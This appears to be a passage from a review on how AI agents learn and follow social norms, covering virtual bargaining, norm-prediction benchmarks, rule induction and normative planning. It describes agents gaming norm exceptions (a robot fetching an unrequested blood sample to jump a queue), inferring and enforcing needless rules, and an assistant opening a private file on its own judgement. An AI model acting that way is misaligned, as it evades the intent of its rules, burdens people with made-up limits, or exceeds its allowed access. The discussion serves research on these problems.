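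The instructions also told models to assume that their decision wouldn't necessarily set a precedent. That may be reasonable for Hank, but a company can run thousands of copies of an assistant that all reason alike. Universalization means considering what would happen if every assistant were free to open a private file whenever it concluded that the owner would agree. Dr Chen might forgive one exception but still reject that policy, especially since the program that benefits from the file also simulates his side of the negotiation. Universalization therefore seems a necessary check on virtual bargaining when the owner can't be reached.

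### The cost of considering more people

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, look at what makes a moral problem expensive to think about. They separate breadth, meaning how many parties and links between them an agent represents, from depth, meaning how many steps ahead it follows the consequences. In their simplest model, the cost is

αb + βbHᵖ

where b is the breadth, H is the depth, α and β are prices and p is at least 1. With a fixed budget, more breadth leaves less depth.

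Suppose both prices are 1, p is 2 and the budget is 1,000. Four people who all affect one another have six links between them, so b is 10 and the agent can look nine steps ahead. Thirteen such people have 78 links, so b is 91 and the agent can look only three steps ahead. A simulated negotiation that works for two flatmates may therefore look too few steps ahead to work for a full waiting room.

Looking too few steps ahead can reverse an agent's decision. In an invented example, a moderator can penalise two extremists in an online network, or also penalise the person who connects them to everyone else. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, penalising all three seems better because it stops the extremism from spreading. But by ten steps ahead, resentment has spread through the connector's many contacts, and penalising only the extremists is better. A moderator whose model lumps all three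 people together can't consider penalising only the extremists.

On this account, rules save effort because they remove options before the agent has to compare them, and contractualist reasoning suits problems with few parties and serious objections. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures and have no data on people. Their model adds to work on resource-rational contractualism by giving a reason to expect simulation to fail as the number of people grows, but it doesn't show at what number of people simulation fails in any real system.

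*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computing capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use. Some people may follow a rule because they believe that doing so is right, even when they have plenty of time to consider an exception.

### Unequal bargainers and unasked people

Agreement can also reproduce an unfair starting point. Suppose a clinic lets patients sell their places in the queue. A patient who is behind on her rent might give up an early place for $20, and a rich patient would pay it. Both prefer the deal, so a simulated negotiation would approve it every week, and the poorer patient would always wait longest. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion, but this one needn't involve any of them.

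Some contractualists avoid the problem by changing the imagined conditions. Rawls has people choose rules without knowing their position in society. A patient who didn't know whether she would be rich or poor might well refuse to let money buy places in the queue. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the policy, given how it would burden them and benefit others. Levine and colleagues accept that their approach could use a standard like these instead. Somebody would still have to choose the standard, and that choice may determine whether a particular queue is acceptable.

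The evidence about people is also narrow. The adults in the studies of the fishing hook, Hank and the queue came from Mechanical Turk, most of whose workers live in the United States, and the children came from a park in Boston. Levine and colleagues claim only that virtual bargaining is acceptable within their participants' culture. Its defenders could say that people in other cultures may use the same method but reach different answers. Where people expect the old to go first, for example, anyone imagining a negotiation in a queue should take that into account, but none of these experiments tested whether they would.

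## How can an agent learn norms that nobody wrote into it?

An agent that simulates a negotiation among people in a queue has to know what those people expect of one another. Programmers cannwrite down all of these expectations, because norms vary so much between settings and many are unwritten. An agent therefore has to learn most norms, either from what people have written about good behaviour or by watching what the members of a group do and what they punish.

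### Learning from text

Researchers began by collecting norms as sentences. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset from 2020, contains rules of thumb that people wrote for everyday situations taken from short stories, the advice column Dear Abby and Reddit forums, including one where readers judge personal conflicts. NormBank, from 2023, sorts norms by the social and cultural setting in which they apply. Researchers used such collections to test programs and to train them. Delphi, for example, was trained to output moral judgements of short descriptions of acts. Large language models depend less on these collections, because their ordinary training text already contains a lot about manners.

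Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, measured how much the models had learned about such norms. They used 555 scenarios that pair 37 acts with 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or reading in church. In 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9 for how appropriate the act was. The researchers asked GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, to estimate the average rating for every scenario. They then compared how far the model's estimates and each person's ratings were from the averages.

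GPT-4.5 came closer than all 555 people. It could answer in decimals, while people had to use whole numbers, but it still beat 553 of them when the researchers rounded its answers. Three later models did nearly as well.

| Model | Average error (points) | People it beat | People it beat with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
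| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favors the models, because only they were predicting the average rating. Suppose half of the raters give an act a 3 and the other half give it a 7. A model that answers 5 has no error, while every person is off by 2 despite accurately reporting their own view. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating an act's appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared standard is. That is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for kissing at the movies, where people may simply disagree.

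*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a 2026 follow-up, removed most of this problem by having 320 people estimate the norms for the same scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme ratings, as if an act had to be either right or wrong, even when the task was to estimate an average. Outperforming the average person is a weaker result than outperforming all 555 people in the earlier study, but the comparison is fairer.

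When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction. Americans gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 was also about four points too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as something a person does alone during the service. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies far too low, perhaps because mumbling usually sounds like a fault, even though it is the least disruptive way to talk in a cinema.

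Averaging the answers of several models therefore helps very little, as the follow-up found. Individual people make worse estimates than the models, but their errors differ, so many of the errors cancel out in an average. Suppose the true average is 6. Two models that give 3 and 4 have an average of 3.5, which is too low. Two people who give 9 and 2 have an average of 5.5. Combining people's estimates with models' estimates worked substantially better than using either alone. Agreement between two models is thus weak evidence that they are right about good manners, and a designer would probably learn more by asking a few people.

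### Recognising norms in pictures

The clinic robot has to work out from its camera what people are doing before it can apply anything it has learned from text, because it isn't given a description such as "reading in church". Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested how much harder it is for models to reason about norms from images than from text. They used GPT-4o to write 30 short stories about five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual and giving up a seat to an elderly person. They then turned each story into a four-panel comic strip. Five models answered eight questions about each version, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

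On average, the models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly from the text and 83.58% from the pictures. GPT-4o did best on both, with 98.75% and 92.5%. It had also produced the stories and pictures, but it still did best on six comic strips from a different image generator. The models had most trouble with stories in which someone scolds a person who broke a norm and then scolds the bystanders for not objecting. The rule that bystanders should object is a metanorm, a norm about how to respond when people break other norms. These models are now old, and the test was fairly easy because the norms were familiar.

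Models score much lower on *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), a harder test with 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The two images in a pair differ in one detail that matters locally. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with four fish in one image and three in the other. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. A model must classify the behaviour in each image as following a local norm, breaking one or having no special meaning, and it scores only if it gets both images right. Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3% of pairs right and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%, compared with 11% for random guessing.

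Misreading the images explains only part of the models' failures. When Yerukola and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score rose to 45.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 40.8%, so both still failed on most pairs. The models did worst on countries such as India, Indonesia and Kenya. Training a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on 64,000 generated images with explanations raised its score from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini's score on images.

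These results are compatible with the success on the 555 scenarios, which were written, concerned American norms, and let an estimate be slightly off without counting as a failure. NormViz also requires a model to distinguish behaviour that honours a custom from behaviour that is merely unremarkable, which may be a finer distinction than a robot usually needs. But a model's scores on written scenarios about American norms are weak evidence that it would work well in a Kenyan clinic.

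### Working out a rule from what people do

An agent can't learn from general reading that the staff of one office never use a particular mug. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) designed agents that infer such norms by watching others. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own goals but also follow a shared set of rules. When several of them pass up something they would normally want, a rule is a likely explanation.

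The agent starts with a list of possible norms and a probability for each. It updates a probability with Bayes' rule every time it sees someone act:

P(norm | action) = P(action | norm) × P(norm) / P(action)

To work out how likely an action is, the agent calculates the value Q of each option to the person, which is lower if there is a norm against it. It assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e^Q, so they usually, but not always, pick the better one.

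Suppose a robot in an office kitchen thinks there is a 10% chance of a rule against using the blue mug. The blue mug stands closest to the coffee machine, so using it is worth 1 to a thirsty colleague and using another mug is worth 0. Without a rule, the colleague takes another mug with a probability of e^0 / (e^0 + e^1), or 27%. If there is a rule and breaking it costs 4, the blue mug is worth −3, and the probability of taking another mug is e^0 / (e^0 + e^−3), or 95%. The robot sees a colleague reach past the blue mug for another one. The probability of a rule is now

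(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.27 × 0.90) = 0.28

It rises to 58% after a second colleague does the same, 83% after a third and 98% after a fifth. If a sixth colleague uses the blue mug, the figure falls only to about 80%, because people sometimes break rules. The robot would have learned much less if the blue mug had been at the back of a cupboard, where people would have had little reason to use it anyway.

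Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated orchard beside a river that gradually gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, one of which required agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river when more than 30% of it was dirty. A newcomer had to find these five among 68 possible norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error had needed millions. The exception was a duty for farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase cleaners around the orchard to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the duty did not exist.

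The newcomer also learned norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. Some of the extra ones overlapped with real norms, since a rule about a river that is 30% dirty also covers one that is 40% dirty. Others arose because the cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty. The newcomer never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55% dirty, so it sometimes concluded that moving then was forbidden. Similarly, a robot in the kitchen that never saw anyone make coffee during a fire drill might conclude that this was forbidden.

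In another experiment, the researchers gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that had to learn the norms. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because everyone followed it and a newcomer had five others to watch. Duties tied to a role tended to die out even when agents lived for 600 steps, because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from.

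These simulations include no punishment. Oldenburg and Tan instead gave each agent a desire to comply with whatever norms it infers, and point out that designers can often do this with machines, though not with people. This was enough for three agents that began without any norms to settle on some shared ones, though many of these norms had no use.

### Why researchers test agents on pointless rules

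People also follow many rules that have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as dress codes and greeting rituals. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call these "silly rules" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* and argue that they help a group by showing its members whether the group enforces its rules.

Suppose someone steals from a workshop about once a year. A new employee might have to wait a year to learn whether the staff would respond. If the staff also scold anyone who wears the wrong colour of apron, she will learn within days that they take their rules seriously. In the simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, groups with silly rules like the apron rule maintained their size better after a shock to members' belief that the group could enforce its important rules, provided the silly rules were a small enough burden. *Silly rules improve the capacity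 of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. On this account, an agent that ignored the apron rule as pointless would miss that it helps people see whether the workshop enforces its rules.

Arbitrary norms are also useful in experiments. A language model that joins the back of an ordinary queue may only be repeating what it has read. But it can't have read that customers of an imaginary café may move only on even-numbered turns, so it has to learn this from the other customers. Researchers use the term "normative competence" for the ability to work out from behaviour and sanctions which norms a group enforces, and to adjust to them.

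### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn norms that nobody wrote into them. It uses 50 arbitrary norms, whereas earlier benchmarks, such as NormAct, used norms that models could have met in their training text. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a simulated place, such as a café or a post office, drawn as a grid. It has two goals, such as reaching a seat and then leaving. A norm may require everyone to leave by the left door, to queue in a zigzag or to sit in an area that depends on the colour of their shirt. Any agent can break the norm, but one that does is marked with a red X that everyone can see. Each breach also takes away 20 points, while each goal earns 10.

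The test has two phases. In the first, the newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and keeps a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm and breaks it, so the newcomer can learn from someone else's mistakes. In the second, the newcomer can no longer change its statement. It has to complete its goals three times in the café and three times in an unfamiliar place, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. It succeeds jointly if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

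| Agent | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% |

None of the four smaller models that Li and colleagues tested got above 4%. Newer models may well do better than any of these.

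GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly always follow the norm when the researchers stated it, so most of its failures came from not finding out what the norm was. The norms it did learn carried over fairly well to new places.

The human figure counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, and the figure confirms this. However, it can't show how a typical person compares with Claude Opus 5, because the model's score includes its failures.

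The models learned mainly from being penalised themselves. Their statements of the norm improved most after their own breaches, less after someone else's and hardly at all after they had watched others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once wrote that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept to this for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and dropped it only when it was penalised itself. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although the models continued to break norms after that. Human participants, by contrast, mostly reported that they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

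If an agent has to offend someone to discover each rule, its colleagues in a real office may lose patience long before it has learned them all. A robot that had watched 173 people use the left-hand door should not have needed a reprimand to do the same.

Li and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to have this ability. They trained it on some norms and tested it on others of the same general type. The best method raised joint success from 0% to 13.7% by teaching the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm. But the trained model still made almost no use of what other agents did. A larger model might benefit more from this training.

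The café is simpler than most real places. The norm never changes, every breach brings an immediate and visible penalty, and the other agents follow scripts. Real colleagues may say nothing when a newcomer breaks a norm, or may complain to someone else a week later.

### Reading the Room

The other main test of normative competence uses silence as the sanction. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a newcomer answer difficult exam questions alongside two more experienced agents. The agents could improve their answers by discussing their reasoning, but the experienced agents shared theirs only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, such as including a star emoji, beginning with the invented word "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". Otherwise they answered "No response." The newcomer was a small model, Gemma-3 4B, and the others were copies of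 GPT-5 nano.

Simply remembering the last ten debates wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. They therefore added a "normative module", a separate step in which a language model rewrites the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They compared four designs:

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the draft to match messages from the experienced agents |
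| Infer + Edit | States a rule that fits those messages, then applies it |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each agent believes and enforces, then states a rule |
| Contrastive | Compares accepted messages with the newcomer's refused ones |

All four module designs helped, but the results varied widely. The simplest, Direct Edit, was the most reliable and followed the norm about 61% of the time. Results also depended on the model running the module. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. The modules could insert a symbol fairly easily but did badly when a norm required a word to appear an exact number of times. The experiment therefore partly measures editing skill, since a model may have the correct rule, such as using "true" exactly twice, and still miscount.

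Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents harmless habits that nobody enforced. If the norm is to include a smiley face, for example, one agent might also write everything in lower case. The newcomers copied these habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the habits most. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, copied them somewhat less. Even modules that had written down the correct norm often listed the habits as required too.

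Children also copy pointless actions, but earlier research found that they do so less when copying leaves them worse off. To see whether models would do the same, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the others long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer and its module were told about the limit. Nearly every combination of module and model then did much worse on both the questions and the norm, and for Gemma 4 31B both results fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate without identifying which behaviour the group enforces.

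The Contrastive module gives stronger support for that conclusion than Direct Edit or Infer + Edit, because it received evidence about sanctions and still copied. Direct Edit is instructed to make a message resemble the examples, and neither it nor Infer + Edit uses the refused messages, so copying is close to what they were built to do.

### Why the two tests disagree about imitation

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model was merely copying the other agents, with a more favourable result. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that carried no penalty, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms. It never stated the habit as the norm, although on one of the other two it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queuing and giving way.

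Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models that ran the modules in the debates. Li and colleagues also tested it only on norms it had already mastered, so it had less to gain from looking for another explanation.

The sanctions also carry different amounts of information. A red X appears on the agent that broke the norm, directly after the offending move. A newcomer in the café that doesn't pause and receives no X has good evidence that pausing is optional. In the debate, "No response" applies to a whole message. If the newcomer leaves out both the smiley face and the lower case, the refusal doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out, the newcomer would have to change one thing at a time, but the modules had no procedure for doing so.

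The two papers also count imitation differently. Wynn and colleagues recorded every copied habit. In the café, a model could pause after every move and still get a perfect score, as long as it reached its goals without breaking the norm. Li and colleagues found many invented rules in what the models wrote about all 50 norms. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one case, the model described a bent queue correctly but added an exit route and areas to avoid.

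The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears. Strong models with clear feedback can act on the right norm without being misled by an irrelevant habit, but they still tend to infer more rules than exist. This may make an agent overcautious more often than rude, but unnecessary rules can still cause problems if the agent enforces them on people.

### Completed patterns or enforced rules

Both tests draw on a theory by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. As both Li and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues describe it, a group classifies behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, and its members sanction what they classify as unacceptable. Norms are the equilibria of this system, meaning nobody gains by deviating alone as long as the others keep enforcing them. Almost any rule can become a norm, whether it forbids theft or wearing the wrong apron.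 A norm differs from a widespread habit in how people respond when someone departs from it.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and Diaz, 2026) proposes that individuals produce appropriate behaviour much as a language model produces text, by completing a pattern that fits the context. In effect, a person answers the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Bicchieri explains conformity through preferences that depend on expectations, but this theory doesn't need to assume preferences or rewards. The theory links explicit norms to adapting to the current context, and implicit norms to long-term memory.

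The two theories have common roots and only partly compete. An earlier account, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), credits Hadfield with a critical part in the vast majority of its ideas, and Leibo and colleagues include social sanctions among the features of norms they set out to explain. One theory is mainly about how a person comes to behave appropriately, and the other is mainly about what keeps a norm in force. They still suggest different things for an agent to attend to.

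The results on the 555 scenarios fit the pattern-completion account well. The models had no experience of social situations or disapproval, yet they predicted what Americans find appropriate better than most Americans could. This shows that an agent can learn a great deal about a society's established norms without experiencing sanctions itself. It doesn't show that norms could exist without sanctions, because text describes them.

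Norms in a small group are a harder case. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) gave models group chats whose members follow an unstated norm, and asked the models to write the next message. In one kind of chat, friends respond to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. Nobody in the chat punishes anyone, so a model can infer the norm only from the pattern of messages. On average, the eight models followed the norm in 33% of the 38 chats. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 47.4%. When the researchers told the models that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, Claude Fable 5 rose to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

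Scores without a hint were low partly because Winiarek and colleagues kept only chats in which an assistant's usual reply would break the norm. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the answers, including its own, which may have favoured it. Still, the best models could evidently find a norm from precedent alone when a hint told them to look for one. That supports the theory that agents can pick up norms from context by completing a pattern. But a chat contains several patterns at once, and a model that has learned to be a sympathetic assistant may complete that pattern instead. Unless the theory explains which pattern a model will complete, it can fit either result.

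The copied habits raise the same difficulty. An agent that only continued patterns would probably write in lower case as well as add the smiley face, much as the newcomers in the debates did. To leave out the lower case, it has to notice that nobody minds when a message lacks it. This supports Hadfield and Weingast's view that enforcement distinguishes norms from habits. However, none of these experiments rules out the possibility that responses to a breach are part of the pattern, and that a better pattern-completion model would learn from them.

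NormGym's results are a problem for both theories if current language models are supposed to resemble people. The models made little use of the compliant behaviour that should have shown them a pattern, and too little use of the penalties that other agents received. People in the same café, however, reported learning largely by watching. Oldenburg and Tan's agents learned norms and kept following some of them without sanctions, but only because their designers had already made them willing to comply. This leaves open how a group gets members to comply when they don't want to.

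The choice of theory also affects how an agent behaves when nobody enforces a norm. In a canteen queue where nobody objects to queue-jumpers, an agent that looked only for sanctions would push in. An agent that continued the usual pattern would wait in line, but it might also copy a regular customer's habit of tapping the counter twice before ordering.

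## How does an agent plan when norms stand between it and its goal?

An agent that has learned a norm must still follow it when breaking it would be quicker. Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to a desk. It can cut through a queue and arrive in 6 steps, or go round the queue in 10. Engineers usually model such a choice as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of what each action leads to. If the robot loses 1 point for each step and nothing else affects its score, its planner, the part of its program that picks actions, sends it through the queue.

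An engineer who wants the robot to go round can forbid the shortcut, subtract points for it, or rank plans first by their breaches and then by their number of steps. The engineer can also leave the planner unchanged and add a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out.

### Penalties, rankings and checkers

If cutting through adds a penalty of p points, the short route totals 6 + p points and the long one totals 10. The robot therefore goes round only if p is more than 4.

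A penalty of 5 works here, but it can stop working without anyone changing it. If the queue grows and the way round takes 12 steps, cutting through costs only 11, so the robot cuts through. If the queue stays the same but the company doubles the cost of a step to speed up deliveries, cutting through costs 17 and going round costs 20, so the robot again cuts through. The robot may also be unsure whether the people in front of it are queuing or just standing there. If it puts the chance of a queue at 30%, the expected penalty is only 1.5, and it cuts through.

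A very high penalty causes the opposite problem. At 1,000 points, even a 1% chance that two people chatting are a queue justifies a detour of almost ten extra steps. If the robot loses 50 points for a failed delivery and a queue blocks the only way to the desk, it gives up whenever the penalty is above 44. A person in its place would say "excuse me" and walk through.

With a strict ranking, the designer doesn't have to choose a numerical penalty for breaking a norm. The planner first compares plans by the norms they break, and counts steps only to choose between plans that tie. The robot goes round the queue whether that takes 10 steps or 12, however large the penalty per step, but it would also go round if that took 500 steps. Small differences in risk can also lead to long detours. If one route takes 10 steps with a 1% chance of bumping into the queue and another takes 60 steps with a 0.9%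 chance, the robot takes the 60-step route. A designer can treat such close risks as ties, but then has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

Forbidding the shortcut, a form of regimentation, gives the same result as the ranking as long as some permitted route exists. The two differ when every route breaks a norm, for example because the detour runs between a doctor and the patient she is talking to. With hard limits on both routes, the robot can't deliver at all. With a ranking that also counts a missed delivery as a breach, it can still choose the least serious of the three breaches.

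A separate checker is the easiest to add to an existing robot, because nobody has to rebuild the planner. But a planner that can't predict what the checker will reject may waste effort or get stuck. For example, the robot might take three steps towards the queue, find its next move blocked, then go back and take the long way, for a total of 16 steps.

### When norms conflict with one another

The robot that must choose between disrupting a queue and disrupting a private conversation needs a way to compare norms. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) give each norm a weight and look for the plan with the lowest weighted total of violations. They write the norms in linear temporal logic, where X φ means that φ is true at the next step, F φ that it is true at some future step, G φ that it is true at every future step, and φ U ψ that φ stays true until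 ψ becomes true.

Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The table gives its four norms, with the formulas slightly simplified.

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are talking | G (¬robotTalks U ¬personTalking) | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | G ¬personInjured | 40,000 |

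The program turns each formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that keeps track of whether events so far fit the norm. It then plans over the rooms and the automata together. At every step, the robot chooses an action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step, so the norm survives the breach, but the robot pays the norm's weight. The planner minimises the expected value of

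Σ γᵗ · wₜ

where wₜ is the combined weight of the norms suspended at step t. The number γ, set to 0.99, makes later breaches count slightly less than earlier ones.

Being able to suspend a norm matters even when the robot has only one. The person keeps making messes and the battery keeps running down, so the rooms can't always be clean. If a planner only maximised the chance of perfect compliance, every plan would have a chance of zero, and the planner would rank cleaning no higher than standing still. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot instead vacuums for as long as it can, recharges and starts again.

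In another scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle dries up in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, because the room stays dirty for three steps, while vacuuming carries a penalty of 200. The robot waits, and cleans up any mess in the other room in the meantime.

Broken glass doesn't dry up, and it injures the person every time they walk in. The person changes rooms with a probability of 0.125 at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums it up, which damages the robot but carries a penalty of only 200.

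In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person is on the phone. The robot needs one step to reach them. There is an 80% chance that the call will still be going on then, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot can then leave the glass on the floor for ever, which adds a penalty of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of about 104 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and doesn't vacuum.

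These decisions look sensible, but the last one depends on γ as much as on the weights. If γ were 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass would be 200 and the total would be about 204, so the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether future breaches should count for less. Adding up weights also means that 8,000 interrupted conversations count as much as one injury. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave a strict ranking of norms to future work. Their planner does, however, rank norms above other goals, which the robot may pursue only with the actions that the norms leave open.

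They chose the weights by hand, so the four scenarios show that the method does what they intended but don't test whether anyone else would agree with the weights. The method is also slow, because n norms can be kept or suspended in 2ⁿ combinations at each step. That is 16 combinations for four norms and over a million for twenty.

### A supervisor for a learning agent

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner needs the probability of each result of each action in advance. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't, but it does need a signal when it has broken a norm. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a "normative supervisor", which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021, to provide that signal. During training, the supervisor translates the agent's situation and the norms in force into a deontic logic with defeasible rules. A theorem prover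 derives what follows from them, and the supervisor uses the result to decide whether to penalise the agent. The engineer therefore doesn't have to list every combination of situation and action that deserves a penalty. For example, if the rules include an exception for a robot that a nurse has waved through the queue, the prover can derive that the robot broke no norm.

The agent learns with two objectives, one for avoiding norm breaches and one for its task. Neufeld reports that this works with several methods of balancing the two, whatever the size of the penalty. In the queue example, by contrast, penalties of 3 and 5 lead to different routes because the planner adds the penalty to the score for the steps. If the planner kept the two scores separate and compared routes on breaches first, it would go around the queue with either penalty.

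Alcaraz (2026) develops this approach further in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Alcaraz argues that logic makes an agent's duties transparent but works poorly in large and uncertain environments, while learning works in such environments but doesn't guarantee what the agent has learned. The thesis therefore combines a learning agent with advisers that use arguments to work out whether a norm applies in the current context.

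Alcaraz also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms. Suppose the delivery robot may pass through the queue when it is carrying an urgent blood sample. It might learn to pick up a sample nobody has asked it to deliver, because this gets its parcels to the desk faster. A supervisor that checked only whether the exception applied would find no breach. Alcaraz proposes ways to counter norm avoidance during training, but the example suggests that every exception that makes a norm more reasonable also gives a learning agent another way to get around it.

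### Noticing that a norm applies

A supervisor can apply a norm about queues only if its description of the scene includes a queue. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulation, every state comes with a list of the facts that are true in it. A robot in a real building has to get those facts from its camera and work out which of them matter.

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model planners can reach a goal while following social norms. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks, such as collecting a parcel, crossing a road or mopping a floor. The planner sees the scene from the agent's position and gets a goal that mentions no norm. It replies with a list of actions, such as moving, waiting, taking something or speaking to someone. In every scene, the agent can reach the goal whether it follows or breaks the relevant norm.

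The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. Across the three models, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. A general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule, such as using the crosswalk, raised it to 63.8%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried other kinds of hint on Gemini 3 Pro alone.

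| Hint | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| General reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint from a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

For the parcel task, the description of relevant facts was that several people were already standing in an ordered line near the pickup point. Descriptions like this one, which doesn't mention any rule, tripled compliance. General norms from NormBank, the collection sorted by setting, made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Pro evidently knew many of the norms already but failed to notice that they applied. This may be why models estimate norms so well for written scenarios such as "reading in church", where somebody has already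 picked out the act and the setting.

The comparison probably overstates the gap between noticing the relevant facts and knowing the norms. A person chose which facts to describe, and that choice is a strong hint about what matters. In a task about finding a friend's ball, the description even included an instruction to consider whether to enter the bedroom. Zhao and colleagues also didn't check whether the five norms from NormBank were relevant to the scene, so a better search might have helped more.

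In the parcel task, the three planners followed the norm in 9.3% of trials without a hint, 35.3% with a general reminder and 32.0% when told not to cut in line. Some of the failures had little to do with noticing the norm, because even when the agent had the rule, it usually didn't manage to find the end of the queue and go there.

Without a hint, no planner put the mop back after cleaning the floor or washed the bowl after eating the bread. Both norms require the agent to do something after reaching its goal, and a trial ended as soon as the planner judged the task complete. A person who mops a friend's floor would usually see putting the mop away as part of the job. When the instructions stated the rule, compliance rose to 50.0% for the mop and 42.7% for the bowl.

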